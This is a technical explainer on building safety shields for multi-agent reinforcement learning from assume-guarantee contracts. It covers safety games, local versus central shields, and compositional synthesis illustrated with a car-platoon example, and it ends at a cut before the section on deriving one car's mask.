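# Assume-guarantee contracts for synthesizing interacting shields

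## What a shield is and why separately built shields depend on each other

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually comes to prefer the actions that earned more. Such an agent will eventually try actions that do damage. A shield is a filter that prevents this during and after training. In each state, it permits only actions after which the agent can still satisfy a given safety specification. Engineers compute the shield in advance from the specification and a simplified model of the environment, so its correctness does not depend on how well the agent has learned.

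When several agents share an environment, the safety of one agent's action often depends on what the others do at the same moment. An assume-guarantee contract makes this dependence explicit by specifying what each agent guarantees and what it may assume about the other agents and the environment. Computer scientists developed the method before shielding existed, to verify concurrent programs by combining smaller proofs about the components into a proof about the whole system. With these contracts, a designer can build a small shield for each agent instead of a single large one for all of them.

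*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields into reinforcement learning. The shield can sit before the agent and give it a list of safe actions, or sit after the agent and replace unsafe choices with safe ones. Penalizing unsafe behaviour is simpler but doesn't guarantee safety. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) trained two agents to cross four grid maps without colliding, and there were no collisions when they used a shield. Without a shield, when each agent learned independently, raising the collision penalty did not reliably end the collisions, and on two of the maps the agents learned to give up on their targets to avoid the penalty. A second algorithm, which takes the other agent into account where conflicts arise, still left some collisions on every map without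 a shield.

### Safety and liveness

Designers usually write the specification in linear temporal logic, a language for describing infinite sequences of states, called traces. The formula G p ("always p") holds if p is true at every step. X p ("next p") holds if p is true at the next step. GF p ("infinitely often p") combines G with F ("eventually") and holds if, at every step, p is true then or at some later step.

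Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the language with a 100-litre hot-water tank that must neither run dry nor overflow, and whose valve must hold each setting for at least three seconds. The formulas G(level > 0) and G(level < 100) require the water level to stay within bounds. The formula G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open)) requires the valve, once it opens, to stay open for two more seconds.

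All of these are safety properties. Every trace that violates a safety property has a finite beginning, called a bad prefix, that no continuation can repair. For example, nothing that happens later can undo a tank overflow. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite prefix. "The valve opens infinitely often" is a liveness property, since a valve that has stayed shut for a year may still open infinitely often afterwards. A safety violation happens at an identifiable step, so a filter on single actions can block the actions that lead to it. A liveness violation has no such step for the filter to block, because keeping the valve shut for one more second never breaks the requirement by itself.

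### The safety game and its winning region

A shield must keep the system out of every state from which a violation is unavoidable, because blocking only the last action before the violation comes too late. A car heading for a cliff, for example, has to brake long before the edge. Designers find these states by solving a safety game, a two-player game in which the system tries to stay in safe states forever, whatever the environment does.

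Alshiekh and colleagues first translate the specification into a finite automaton that reaches an error state exactly when the trace has become a bad prefix. A second automaton gives a coarse model of the environment. Each state of the resulting game is a pair of states, one from each automaton. In game state g, the environment picks an observation l, the system answers with an action a, and the play moves to δ(g, l, a). The system wins if the play never leaves the set F of safe states. The game ignores probabilities, so the system must account for everything the model permits the environment to do, however unlikely.

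The winning region W is the set of states from which the system has a winning strategy. An algorithm finds it by elimination:

W₀ = F

Wₖ₊₁ = { g ∈ Wₖ : for every l there is an a with δ(g, l, a) ∈ Wₖ }

The first round discards the safe states from which the environment can force a violation in one step. Each later round discards the states from which it can force the play into a state already discarded. The process stops because the game is finite and the sets only shrink. The remaining states form the greatest fixed point of the elimination step, which is the largest set of safe states that the system can always stay inside.

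The water tank game, which has 602 states, illustrates this elimination. While the valve is open, up to 2 litres flow in per second and possibly nothing flows out. At 98 litres with one more second of compulsory opening, the level may reach 100, so the algorithm discards that state. It then discards the state at 96 litres with two compulsory seconds left. It keeps the state at 94 litres with the valve closed, because the system can leave the valve closed, but opening it would lead to a discarded state. If the valve opens at 93 litres, the level reaches 99 at most by the end of the compulsory opening. The finished shield therefore blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, a threshold that is not in the specification.

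Once W is known, the action mask, the set of actions that the shield leaves open, takes one line:

mask(g, l) = { a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W }

This is the most permissive shield. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, recall the standard result that it is unique and equals the union of all shields for the same property. The union is safe because every action in it, whichever shield contributed it, leads back into W, where some safe continuation exists. This argument fails for liveness properties. If a valve must eventually open, a mask could permit keeping it shut at every step because it can still open later, and an agent could then keep it shut forever.

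Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, allowing it would carry a positive probability of a violation. Both this result and the shield's guarantee are relative to the model. If the real environment does something that the model excludes, the game counts the play as won by the system and the guarantee no longer holds. This matters in practice because an accurate model can be hard to write. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis report in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that they wrote several versions of their environment models, each with "subtle but serious bugs", before they had accurate ones.

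### One shield for the whole team

The direct extension to several agents is a central shield, which treats the team as a single player whose action is a tuple with one entry per agent. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues give the example of a corridor of six cells with two agents in neighbouring cells. The shield observes only the signed distance between them. If the left agent stays and the right agent moves left, they collide, so the shield changes the pair (stay, left) to (stay, stay). A central shield can permit every safe combination of actions.

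The computation needed to synthesize a central shield grows quickly with the number of agents, because the state space is a product. If each agent has m local states and k actions, n agents have up to mⁿ joint states and kⁿ joint actions. With the five moves of a grid world, two agents have 25 joint actions and ten agents have nearly ten million. Coarse observations such as relative distance help only to a limited extent. On their grid maps, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not synthesize a central shield for more than two agents. Brorholt and colleagues tried to synthesize one for two controlled cars following a third, but stopped after 12 hours with less than 3% of the computation done. After they cut the permitted distance between cars from 200 to 50, synthesizing a central shield took 78 minutes. Synthesizing separate shields for the same reduced problem took 3 seconds, but those shields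 relied on guarantees that the designers had supplied.

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tried to limit the computation by giving each region of the map its own shield. An agent at a border can move from one region to the next only if both shields allow it. With four agents, there were no collisions in 20,000 training episodes, against about 207 and 14,419 for unshielded learners in the two test scenarios. Brorholt and colleagues object that this no longer reduces the computation once many agents interact. The regional shields also have to coordinate their responses while the agents run.

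That second difficulty, communication, affects central shields generally, and Melcer and colleagues trace it to two causes. First, one agent's safe choices may depend on the simultaneous choices of the others. If the rule is that an even number of agents must pick a certain action, no agent can tell by itself whether picking it is safe. The second cause is the shield's memory. For example, agents might each operate a valve and see the water flowing through every pipe but not the settings of the other valves. A dry pipe's valve may be closed, or open with no water coming through just then. If the shield's next state depends on which it is, an agent that can't communicate with the others can't work out what the shield permits next.

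### Local shields without promises

A local shield uses only what one agent observes and restricts only that agent's actions, so it does not need a communication link. Its designer must still decide what to assume about the agent's teammates. The cautious choice is to treat them as part of the hostile environment and permit an action only if it is safe whatever they do.

Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) illustrate the problem with a minimal example in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Two agents each pick 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is that both pick 1, so the safe set is {(0,0), (1,0), (0,1)}. The team gets the highest reward from (1,0). Agent 1 cannot rule out that agent 2 will pick 1, so a cautious mask forbids agent 1 from picking 1. The same reasoning applies to agent 2. This leaves only (0,0), so the team can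 no longer reach (1,0), the best safe outcome.

If each shield instead permits every action that is safe against at least one teammate choice, both agents can pick 1 and collide. A promise avoids both errors. If agent 2 promises to always play 0, agent 1's shield can permit 1 again, which restores (1,0) without allowing (1,1).

| Rule for building the masks | Agent 1 may play | Agent 2 may play | Joint actions admitted |
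|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against every teammate action | 0 | 0 | (0,0) |
| Safe against some teammate action | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | all four, including (1,1) |
| Agent 2 promises to play 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 | (0,0), (1,0) |
| Agent 1 promises to play 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 | (0,0), (0,1) |

Masks that work independently allow every combination of one agent's permitted actions with the other's, so the joint actions they allow always form a product. The three safe pairs do not form a product, because any product that contains both (1,0) and (0,1) also contains (1,1). So no pair of local masks can match the central shield here, with or without a contract. A contract selects one safe product over another, and the reward determines which is better. Agent 2's own shield must also enforce the promise by blocking 1. If each shield assumed that the other agent would play 0 and neither enforced it, they would allow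 the collision.

In this example caution reduces reward, but it can also leave no shield at all. With two agents, the earlier rule about even numbers requires both to pick 1 or both to pick 0. Each choice is unsafe against one of the teammate's choices, so both cautious masks are empty. More realistic cases have the same structure. In a line of cars, for instance, no car can stop the one behind from driving into it through its own actions alone.

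In three of the six benchmarks Adalat and colleagues used, the specifications they chose admitted no cautious local shields. In one of these, a warehouse simulation called RWARE, an unloaded robot must not keep blocking a robot that carries a requested shelf. Whether a move clears the way depends on what the carrier does in the same step, so the blocking robot's mask can end up empty. In another, Pressure Plate, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, crosses to a goal. Until it reaches the goal, the runner must always have a way back. A shield that allows for the door-holders walking off at any moment has to keep the runner out of the doorways, so the runner can't reach the goal. The team chose these specifications to test a method that relies on promises, so three in six is not an estimate of how common the problem is.

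The main alternative to contracts is to compute the central shield first and then split it into local ones, as Melcer and colleagues proposed in 2022. For each shield state and observation, their algorithm starts from one safe joint action and tries to add further actions agent by agent. It keeps an addition only if every combination it creates is safe and every agent can still work out the shield's next state. In the 0/1 example, starting from (0,0) and trying agent 1 first, it adds 1 for agent 1, then rejects 1 for agent 2 because that would permit (1,1). The outcome is the same as under agent 2's promise. If agent 2 came first, (1,0) would be lost instead, and the algorithm fixes the order without looking at the reward. On grid maps with two agents, splitting the shield only slightly reduced the average number of permitted joint actions per shield state, from 23.30 to 22.07, and neither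 kind of shield consistently led to better learning. The average slightly understates the effect, since the losses occur where agents are close together and coordination matters most. The 2022 algorithm also requires that all agents derive the same safety-relevant observation. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) drops that requirement, but the general problem is then undecidable, and the method sometimes reports failure although a suitable set of local shields exists. Both versions need a finished central shield as input, so they remove the communication at run time but not the exponential computation needed to build that shield.

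## Writing a contract: what each agent promises and when a promise counts as kept

Before building any shield, the designer writes a contract that states what each agent promises the others. The contract's wording determines which shields can exist. A promise is of little use if the agent that makes it cannot keep it, or if nobody can detect a breach.

### What a promise may mention and who can break it

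Adalat and colleagues give each agent a local alphabet, a list of the propositions (yes-or-no facts about the current state) that its obligation may mention. A contract is a tuple ⟨φ1, …, φn⟩ with one obligation per agent. It can certify safety only if every trace that satisfies all the obligations also satisfies the team's specification Φ.

In the 0/1 example, let pᵢ mean that agent i picks 1, so that Φ = G ¬(p1 ∧ p2). The contract ⟨true, G ¬p2⟩ passes the test. In it, agent 1 promises nothing and agent 2 promises always to pick 0. The contract ⟨G ¬(p1 ∧ p2), true⟩ also passes. Here agent 1 promises the team's specification and agent 2 promises nothing, but agent 1 can keep that promise on its own only by never picking 1.

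An agent's local alphabet determines what its obligation may mention, but the agent may not fully control everything in that alphabet, so the designer also has to check who can break each promise. Car 1 can break the promise "car 2 stays at least 10 metres behind car 1" by reversing. Only car 2 can break the promise "car 2 brakes whenever the gap is below 30 metres", even though it mentions the same gap. The braking promise is weaker, however, so the designer needs something more, such as a promise from car 1 about how hard it brakes, to show that the cars stay apart.

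Adalat and colleagues allow only safety promises. Their formulas combine propositions and negated propositions using "and", "or", X and the weak until operator W. The formula φ W ψ requires φ to hold until ψ does, or forever if ψ never does. An algorithm compiles each obligation into a monitor, an automaton that detects bad prefixes. The agent has kept its promise as long as its monitor has not detected one. A policy satisfies a formula only if every execution it can produce does, so a promise that holds in 99.9% of runs counts as broken.

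The promise "robot 2 eventually leaves the doorway" would help a robot waiting on the other side, but it is a liveness promise with no bad prefix, so a monitor can never detect a violation. Adding a deadline turns it into a safety promise. If d means that robot 2 is in the doorway, G(d → (X ¬d ∨ XX ¬d ∨ XXX ¬d)) requires robot 2 to leave within three steps.

Robot 2 may be unable to leave the doorway within three steps if another robot blocks its way. An agent can enforce a promise alone only if the promise is realizable whatever the other agents do. A promise to always pick 0 meets this condition, but a promise to leave the doorway within three steps is realizable only if the other robots promise to keep the exit clear. Adalat and colleagues therefore let each agent assume that all the others meet their obligations while it meets its own. Because the agents rely on one another, this approach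 needs its own proof of soundness.

### Three readings of the same pair of specifications

The requirement "agent 1 meets φ1 and agent 2 meets φ2" doesn't specify what each agent may expect of the other. *Assume-Guarantee Synthesis* (Chatterjee and Henzinger, 2007) compares three ways to settle this. It starts with two concurrent programs, called processes, that leave some choices open. A scheduler decides which process moves next, and it is fair if each process gets infinitely many turns. Synthesis fixes the open choices so that the specifications hold under every fair scheduler.

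The table gives the conditions for each reading. A "free" agent may resolve its open choices in any way its program text allows.

| Reading | Agent 1 fixed, agent 2 free | Agent 2 fixed, agent 1 free | Both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | no condition | no condition | φ1 ∧ φ2 |
| Adversarial | φ1 | φ2 | φ1 ∧ φ2 follows |
| Assume-guarantee | φ2 → φ1 | φ1 → φ2 | φ1 ∧ φ2 |

Under the assume-guarantee reading, each agent expects the other to put its own specification first and to harm it only when doing so doesn't compromise that specification. The condition in the last column is necessary because both implications also hold when both agents violate their specifications. If an engineer later replaces agent 2 with another program that meets φ2 when it runs alongside agent 1, φ1 still holds.

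### Two processes and one critical section

Chatterjee and Henzinger test the three readings on mutual exclusion, a standard problem in concurrent programming. Two processes share a resource that only one may use at a time. Programmers call the part of each program that uses the resource its critical section.

To request entry, process 1 sets flag1 to true and turn to 2, then waits while some guard condition holds. When it leaves the critical section it sets flag1 to false, pauses for as long as it likes, possibly forever, and starts again. Process 2 does the same with flag2 and sets turn to 1. With crᵢ for "process i is in its critical section", each process has the specification

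φᵢ = G ¬(cr1 ∧ cr2) ∧ G(flagᵢ → F crᵢ)

The first part forbids both processes from being inside at once, and either process can violate it. The second part requires any process that requests entry to eventually enter. The synthesis algorithm has to choose each process's guard from eight candidates.

Under the cooperative reading, one solution is that process 1 waits while turn = 2, process 2 waits while turn = 1, and both always make another request. This works because each new request gives the other process its turn. But if process 2 makes one request and then pauses forever, process 1 eventually sets turn to 2 and waits forever.

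The adversarial reading has no solution. While process 1 is in its critical section, process 2 can set turn to 1, use the guard "wait while turn = 2", and enter too. Process 1 can prevent this only by never entering, which violates the second part of φ1.

Under the assume-guarantee reading, that attack no longer counts against process 1, because it violates φ2 as well. The attacks that do count are those in which process 2 meets φ2 and process 1 waits forever. Chatterjee and Henzinger find one for seven of process 1's eight guards. For example:

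- If process 1 waits while turn = 2, process 2 can let it set turn to 2, use the critical section once, and pause forever.
- If process 1 waits while flag2 is true, process 2 can keep making requests, and the scheduler can give process 1 its turns only when flag2 is true.

The remaining guard is "wait while flag2 is true and turn = 2". Process 1 can enter if process 2 pauses, because flag2 is then false, or if process 2 returns, because it then sets turn to 1. Process 2 could keep process 1 out only by requesting entry and never entering, which would violate φ2. Adding the mirror-image guard for process 2 gives Peterson's protocol, a well-known mutual exclusion algorithm.

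### Secure equilibria

To solve such problems without checking cases by hand, Chatterjee and Henzinger use a game-theoretic notion from Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jurdzinski (2004), in *Games with Secure Equilibria*. Each player first maximizes its own payoff and then, among equally good outcomes, minimizes the opponent's. Let the payoff be 1 if a player's specification holds and 0 if it does not. Player 1 then ranks the pairs (own payoff, opponent's payoff) as follows:

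(1,0) ≻ (1,1) ≻ (0,0) ≻ (0,1)

In a secure equilibrium, neither player can reach an outcome it ranks higher by changing its strategy alone. Suppose the equilibrium has payoffs (1,1). Player 2 would prefer an outcome where φ2 holds and φ1 fails, but it cannot reach one by changing its strategy, so player 1's strategy ensures φ2 → φ1. By the same argument, player 2's strategy ensures φ1 → φ2.

The algorithm treats the scheduler as a third player and computes these sets of states:

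- U1 contains the states from which agent 1 can ensure φ1 alone, under every fair scheduler.
- Z1 contains the states from which agent 1 and a fair scheduler can together satisfy φ1 and make φ2 fail without leaving U1.
- U2 and Z2 are the same with the agents exchanged.
- W contains the states from which the two agents can jointly ensure φ1 ∧ φ2 under every fair scheduler while avoiding Z1 and Z2.

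In Z1, agent 1 can harm agent 2 without harming itself, so nothing deters it. Chatterjee and Henzinger proved that assume-guarantee synthesis has a solution exactly when the initial state is in W.

The theorem has a weak point, because an equilibrium among three players also fixes the scheduler's strategy, whereas the assume-guarantee conditions must hold under every fair scheduler. Suppose agent 2 can either satisfy both specifications or pass the decision to the scheduler, which then chooses between violating both and violating only φ1. If the scheduler's strategy is to violate both, agent 2 has no reason to pass the decision on, and the players are in a secure equilibrium. If the scheduler instead violates only φ1, passing the decision on satisfies φ2 but not φ1, so φ2 → φ1 fails. Brenguier, Raskin and Sankur (2015) say in an appendix to *Assume-Admissible Synthesis* that secure equilibria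 do not capture assume-guarantee synthesis, and they give another test. With two players and no scheduler, the two notions agree.

Brenguier and colleagues also object to some of the solutions that the assume-guarantee conditions accept. In their example, an operating system runs two tasks whenever a device driver requests them. The two programs could be written to follow one exact sequence of requests and responses. If either detected a deviation, the system would stop running tasks and the driver would constantly request both, so each would make the other fail its specification. This pair meets the assume-guarantee conditions, but it makes little sense for a driver and an operating system to depend on such threats.

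Threats of this kind also make it hard to build the two agents' strategies separately. If two teams take their strategies from different valid solutions, each strategy may treat the other's first move as a deviation. Brenguier and colleagues call such a set of solutions not rectangular, meaning that it is not a product of one set of strategies per agent. Local action masks always combine as a product, so a shield designer needs a contract under which every permitted combination works.

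Brenguier and colleagues obtain a product of strategy sets by assuming instead that the other agents play admissible strategies, which are those that no other strategy dominates. One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well for its owner against everything the others might do, and better against something. Each agent must choose an admissible strategy that meets its specification against all admissible strategies of the others. Any combination of such strategies then meets every agent's specification. The assumption is doubtful for agents that are still learning, since an exploring agent will play dominated strategies unless its shield prevents it.

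### When agents cannot see everything

Chatterjee and Henzinger's algorithm lets every process read every variable. In the mutual-exclusion example, a solution may therefore make process 1's guard depend on whether process 2 is pausing, which is private to process 2. Local shields cannot use another agent's private information.

Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues therefore let the designer list the variables that each open choice may depend on (*Assume-Guarantee Synthesis for Concurrent Reactive Programs with Partial Information*, 2014). When they allowed each guard to read only `turn` and the other process's flag, Peterson's protocol was the only solution. Their experiments also show the weakness of the cooperative reading, since their tool returned a cooperative solution in which process 2 would wait forever if someone changed process 1 to pause indefinitely.

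The assume-guarantee solution then allowed process 2 to be extended without redoing the other process. The extension added a variable that had to be true infinitely often and false infinitely often. Finding the original solution and then refining process 2 took 74 seconds, while synthesizing both processes from the extended specification took 263 seconds.

The difficulty of the general problem depends on what the agents can see and whether they may add memory. In the table, "memoryless" means the synthesized processes may not add variables of their own, and the input size includes the whole game graph.

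| Specification | Memoryless, full information | Memoryless, partial information | Any memory, full information | Any memory, partial information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | polynomial | NP-complete | polynomial | undecidable |
| GR(1) | NP-complete | NP-complete | polynomial | undecidable |
| Full temporal logic | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | undecidable |

No known algorithm solves NP-complete or PSPACE-complete problems in polynomial time. 2EXPTIME-complete problems need doubly exponential time in the worst case. For an undecidable problem, no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

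Under full information, additional memory makes it easier to synthesize a process that satisfies a GR(1) specification. For example, a process that must visit two places infinitely often can alternate between them if it records which it visited last. Without memory, it has to make the same choice every time it returns to a state, and it is hard to find a set of fixed choices that keeps it visiting both places.

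The last column matters most for local shields, because even plain safety is undecidable there. Bloem and colleagues limit the number of additional memory variables to a bound b, which makes each bounded problem decidable. They pass this problem to a constraint solver and raise b if there is no solution. The procedure eventually finds a solution if one exists, but otherwise it may run forever, so stopping at some b does not show that the contract is impossible to meet.

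### Satisfying an implication by breaking its assumption

The formula "assumption → guarantee" is true whenever the assumption is false, so an agent can satisfy it by making the assumption fail. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a coach who promises to win a match provided that no player gets injured, and who then injures one of his own players. Their formal example has an environment that sends requests r and a system that answers with grants g:

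(GF r ∧ G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → X g)

The assumption is that requests keep coming, but no request follows another until there has been a grant. The guarantee is a grant one step after every request. A system that never grants anything satisfies the formula, because after one request the environment must either send no more requests, which violates GF r, or send another without a grant, which violates the rest of the assumption.

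This works because the environment cannot keep the assumption without the system's help. If the environment could enforce the assumption alone, the system could not make it fail. A designer can test for this by swapping the roles of system and environment and checking whether the assumption is realizable. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) requires this in its definition of an environment assumption. Bloem and colleagues consider the condition rather strong, and the mutual-exclusion example supports their view, since neither process can enforce its specification alone.

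A shield built from the implication alone stops restricting its agent once a teammate has broken a safety promise. The implication is then true whatever happens next, so every later state is in the winning region and the most permissive mask allows every action, including those that lead to an avoidable collision.

The survey by Bloem and colleagues sets four goals. A system should meet its guarantees when the assumptions hold, do as well as it can when they fail, keep trying when it cannot force success, and help the environment keep the assumptions. Plain implication meets only the first goal. The next table shows how three approaches score the possible outcomes. Only the order of the scores within a column has meaning.

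| Outcome | Plain implication | Error-resilient and robust synthesis | Cooperative approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption and guarantee both hold | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Only the guarantee holds | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Only the assumption holds | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Neither holds | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Error-resilient synthesis extends the range of behaviour under which the guarantees still hold, but provides no guarantees outside that range. For example, a k-resilient system tolerates up to k violations of safety assumptions between periods of normal behaviour, if those periods are long enough for it to recover.

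Robust synthesis lets a system break some guarantees when its assumptions fail, but tries to keep the violations in proportion to the failure. Suppose a system must answer two kinds of request, never both at once, and assumes that they never arrive together. If they do, a contract written as a plain implication from assumptions to guarantees lets the system ignore all requests from then on. A robust system would miss one request and continue answering the rest. Counting the steps at which a violation occurs can measure such losses for safety properties, but not for liveness properties.

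When the system cannot force success, best-effort methods look for admissible strategies, which keep open the chance that the environment will cooperate. Other methods call in a human operator or assign probabilities to the environment's behaviour. Probabilities alone do not give the guarantee a shield needs, because a strategy that does best against average behaviour may still lose to an adversary.

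Assume-guarantee synthesis is the remedy closest to a contract between agents. It requires both specifications to hold when the agents run together, so an agent cannot succeed merely by breaking the assumption. It can fail even when a cooperative solution exists. In another example from the survey, process 1 must raise a signal infinitely often but never twice in a row. Process 2 must copy that signal one step later and never leave its own signal low for two steps in a row. Both can succeed if process 1 raises its signal every second step. But process 1's specification also permits longer gaps, and then process 2 cannot meet its own specification. The designer could repair the contract by having process 1 promise to raise its signal every second step.

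Rational synthesis proposes a strategy to each component and assumes that each will follow it unless it can gain by deviating. The system may fail if a component switches to another behaviour that meets its specification. The GR(1) fragment has a stricter form of implication that closes the loophole for safety but not liveness guarantees. Bloem and colleagues concluded that no approach they reviewed met all four goals.

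Adalat and colleagues avoid the loophole differently. Their certification checks that the masks preserve every agent's obligation simultaneously, so an agent's promise does not count as kept merely because its assumption failed.

### Replacing one contract and combining two

The implication also omits information that designers need when they change or combine components. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) treats a contract as a pair (A, G), which keeps the assumption A separate from the guarantee G. A component implements the contract if all its behaviour that satisfies A also satisfies G. An environment is valid for the contract if it satisfies A.

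Contract (A′, G′) refines (A, G) if it accepts every environment that (A, G) accepts and every component that implements it also implements (A, G). In logical terms, A must entail A′, and A′ → G′ must entail A → G.

Suppose robot 2's contract assumes that robot 1 stays out of a doorway while robot 2 crosses, and guarantees that robot 2 clears the doorway within five steps. One refinement of this contract assumes nothing and guarantees that robot 2 clears the doorway within three steps. An engineer can install a shield for the new contract without rebuilding the shields that relied on the old one. A contract with the same three-step guarantee is not a refinement if it assumes that robot 1 stays out of the whole room, because robot 1's contract doesn't guarantee that.

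The contracts (A, G) and (true, A → G) are implemented by the same components, but the first requires the environment to satisfy A, while the second accepts any environment. If a designer stores only the implication, the contract no longer records what the other agents must do.

Two contracts are compatible if some environment lets both components run together with their assumptions satisfied. Each component may supply part of what the other assumes. The combined contract asks the outside world only for what is still missing, which is the weakest assumption A that meets two conditions:

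A ∧ G2 entails A1, and A ∧ G1 entails A2

In the 0/1 example, agent 1 assumes that agent 2 always picks 0, and agent 2 guarantees this without any assumptions of its own. Agent 2's guarantee fully covers agent 1's assumption, so A is true and the contracts are compatible. Two contracts would be incompatible if robot 1's assumed that a door stays open, robot 2's assumed that it stays shut, and neither robot operated the door. No building could satisfy both assumptions, even though an engineer could design a correct shield for each robot.

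## Building shields one after another when no dependency is circular

A designer with a compatible contract must still compute the shields, and the contract is useful only if they can do so without using the team's joint state space. Brorholt and colleagues showed how to do this for acyclic contracts, where the agents can be ordered so that each relies only on earlier ones.

They started from a standard rule for verifying programs that run side by side. Write ⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩ for "component C guarantees G, assuming A", and ∥ for "running together with". For three components, the rule is:

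from ⟨true⟩ C₁ ⟨G₁⟩, ⟨G₁⟩ C₂ ⟨G₂⟩ and ⟨G₂⟩ C₃ ⟨Φ⟩, conclude ⟨true⟩ C₁ ∥ C₂ ∥ C₃ ⟨Φ⟩

An agent's policy keeps changing throughout training, unlike the finished programs checked in verification, so its shield must enforce the agent's guarantee for every policy the agent might learn. Brorholt and colleagues also let agent i rely on the guarantees of all earlier agents, not just the one directly before it.

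Their method has four steps:

1. List the state variables that each agent observes.
2. Write an obligation for each agent, and number the agents so that agent i relies only on the obligations φ1, …, φᵢ₋₁.
3. For each agent i, remove from the system all behaviour that those earlier obligations exclude.
4. Project what remains onto agent i's variables and solve the safety game there. The solution is agent i's local shield.

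An obligation here is a set of safe states, not a temporal formula. To express a promise such as "leave the doorway within three steps", the designer has to include in the state a step counter that the agent can observe.

### Projecting the system onto what one agent observes

The projection prjᵢ(s) keeps only the variables of state s that agent i observes. Agent i's local model has a transition from observation o to observation o′ under its own action aᵢ whenever some joint action containing aᵢ leads from a full state that projects to o to one that projects to o′. The model treats everything the agent cannot see or control, including its teammates' actions, as a choice of the environment. The local model therefore allows every behavior the real system does, and possibly more, so a shield that is safe in the local model is also safe in the real system.

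The set of safe states needs the opposite treatment. If the designer projects it in the ordinary way, an observation counts as safe when at least one matching full state is safe. The restricted projection requires all of them to be safe:

restrictedᵢ(φ) = { o : every state s with prjᵢ(s) = o is in φ }

Brorholt and colleagues show why this is necessary with a counterexample structured like the earlier 0/1 example. Two agents each see and control one bit, which starts at 0, and only the state (1,1) is unsafe. Under the ordinary projection, agent 1 may treat the observation 1 as safe because the full state (1,0) is safe. The same holds for agent 2, so both may set their bits to 1 and reach (1,1). The restricted projection discards the observation 1 because (1,1) also matches it, which leaves each agent with the cautious mask.

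The two projections give the same result whenever an obligation mentions only variables that the agent observes. Designers have good reason to prefer such obligations, because projecting them loses nothing.

A local shield that enforces the restricted projection of φᵢ also keeps the full system inside φᵢ. Suppose instead that agent i always follows its mask and the system still reaches a state outside φᵢ. Dropping the variables that agent i does not observe turns this run into a run of the local model. The local shield permits every action in the local run, but the run ends in an observation that the restricted projection excludes, which contradicts the definition of a local shield.

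If every agent has a local shield for its obligation, the shields together enforce all the obligations, without any promises between agents. Brorholt and colleagues concede that this result is often useless in practice because the local shields may not exist.

### Adding the earlier obligations

Promises enter through the system on which each local game is played. Let T be the full system. For agent i, let Tᵢ be what is left of T after deleting every transition that the most permissive central shield for φ1 ∩ … ∩ φᵢ₋₁ would block. Agent 1 has no predecessors, so T₁ = T. The theorem of Brorholt and colleagues is then:

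If each local shield enforces restrictedᵢ(φᵢ) in the projection of Tᵢ, and the combination of the local shields exists, the combined shield keeps T inside φ₁ ∩ … ∩ φₙ.

The designer chooses the obligations so that this intersection lies inside the team's specification Φ.

The proof is by induction on the order of the agents. Agent 1's shield enforces φ1 whatever the others do. Suppose the shields of agents 1 to i−1 together enforce their obligations. The most permissive shield for those obligations is the union of all shields that enforce them, so it permits every joint action that these local shields permit. Every transition in the system agent i actually faces is therefore also in Tᵢ. Agent i's shield enforces φᵢ in Tᵢ, and removing transitions cannot create a violation, so the shield also enforces φᵢ in the actual system. The induction has to start from an agent that relies on no other,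 so it could not start with agent 1 if agents 1 and 2 relied on each other.

In the two-bit example, agent 1's promise to keep its bit at 0 lets agent 2 set its own bit to 1, provided that agent 2 has no obligation of its own. A designer could easily make the mistake of giving agent 2 the team's specification as its obligation, thinking this harmless because T₂ no longer contains a transition to (1,1). The restricted projection would still discard the observation 1, because it checks an observation against every matching state, including states that the system can no longer reach, so agent 1's promise would not help agent 2.

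The theorem requires that the combined shield "exists", meaning that in every state, at least one available joint action satisfies all the masks. Brorholt and colleagues call such shields compatible. If each agent can act independently of the others, non-empty masks are enough, because any combination of permitted actions is available. Compatibility can fail when the model rules out some joint actions. Suppose two robots share a charger that only one can use at a time, and both batteries are so low that each mask contains only "charge". Each robot could charge if the other did something else, but the model has no joint action in which both charge.

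The guarantee also requires every agent's first observation to be in the winning region of its own local game, because a shield cannot enforce the agent's specification from outside that region.

### Why a car needs a promise from the car behind

Brorholt and colleagues apply the method to a line of n cars, numbered from back to front. Agents drive cars 1 to n−1, and the environment drives car n. Once a second, each car chooses an acceleration of −2, 0 or 2 m/s². Speeds stay between −10 and 20 m/s, so cars can reverse. Car i observes its own speed vᵢ, the speed vᵢ₊₁ of the car ahead, and the gap dᵢ between them. Every gap must stay above 0 and below 200 metres.

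The obvious obligation for car i is 0 < dᵢ < 200, which concerns only the gap in front of it. But every car except car 1, which has no car behind it, can lose its game because of the car behind. Two cars that collide enter a "damaged" state in which both stop and no longer respond to control. If car i−1 runs into car i, car i cannot move away when car i+1 reverses towards it. The local game allows the environment to do this, so car i has no shield when i > 1.

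Observing the gap behind it would not help car i, which may have nowhere to go if one car is close behind and another close ahead. Car i needs a guarantee that car i−1 will never hit it. Car i−1's shield already enforces this because dᵢ₋₁ > 0 is part of its own safe set, so adding the guarantee places no further restriction on car i−1. With rear collisions ruled out, car i's game involves only car i and the car ahead, exactly like car 1's game. Synthesis proceeds from the back of the line to the front.

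### Deriving one car's mask

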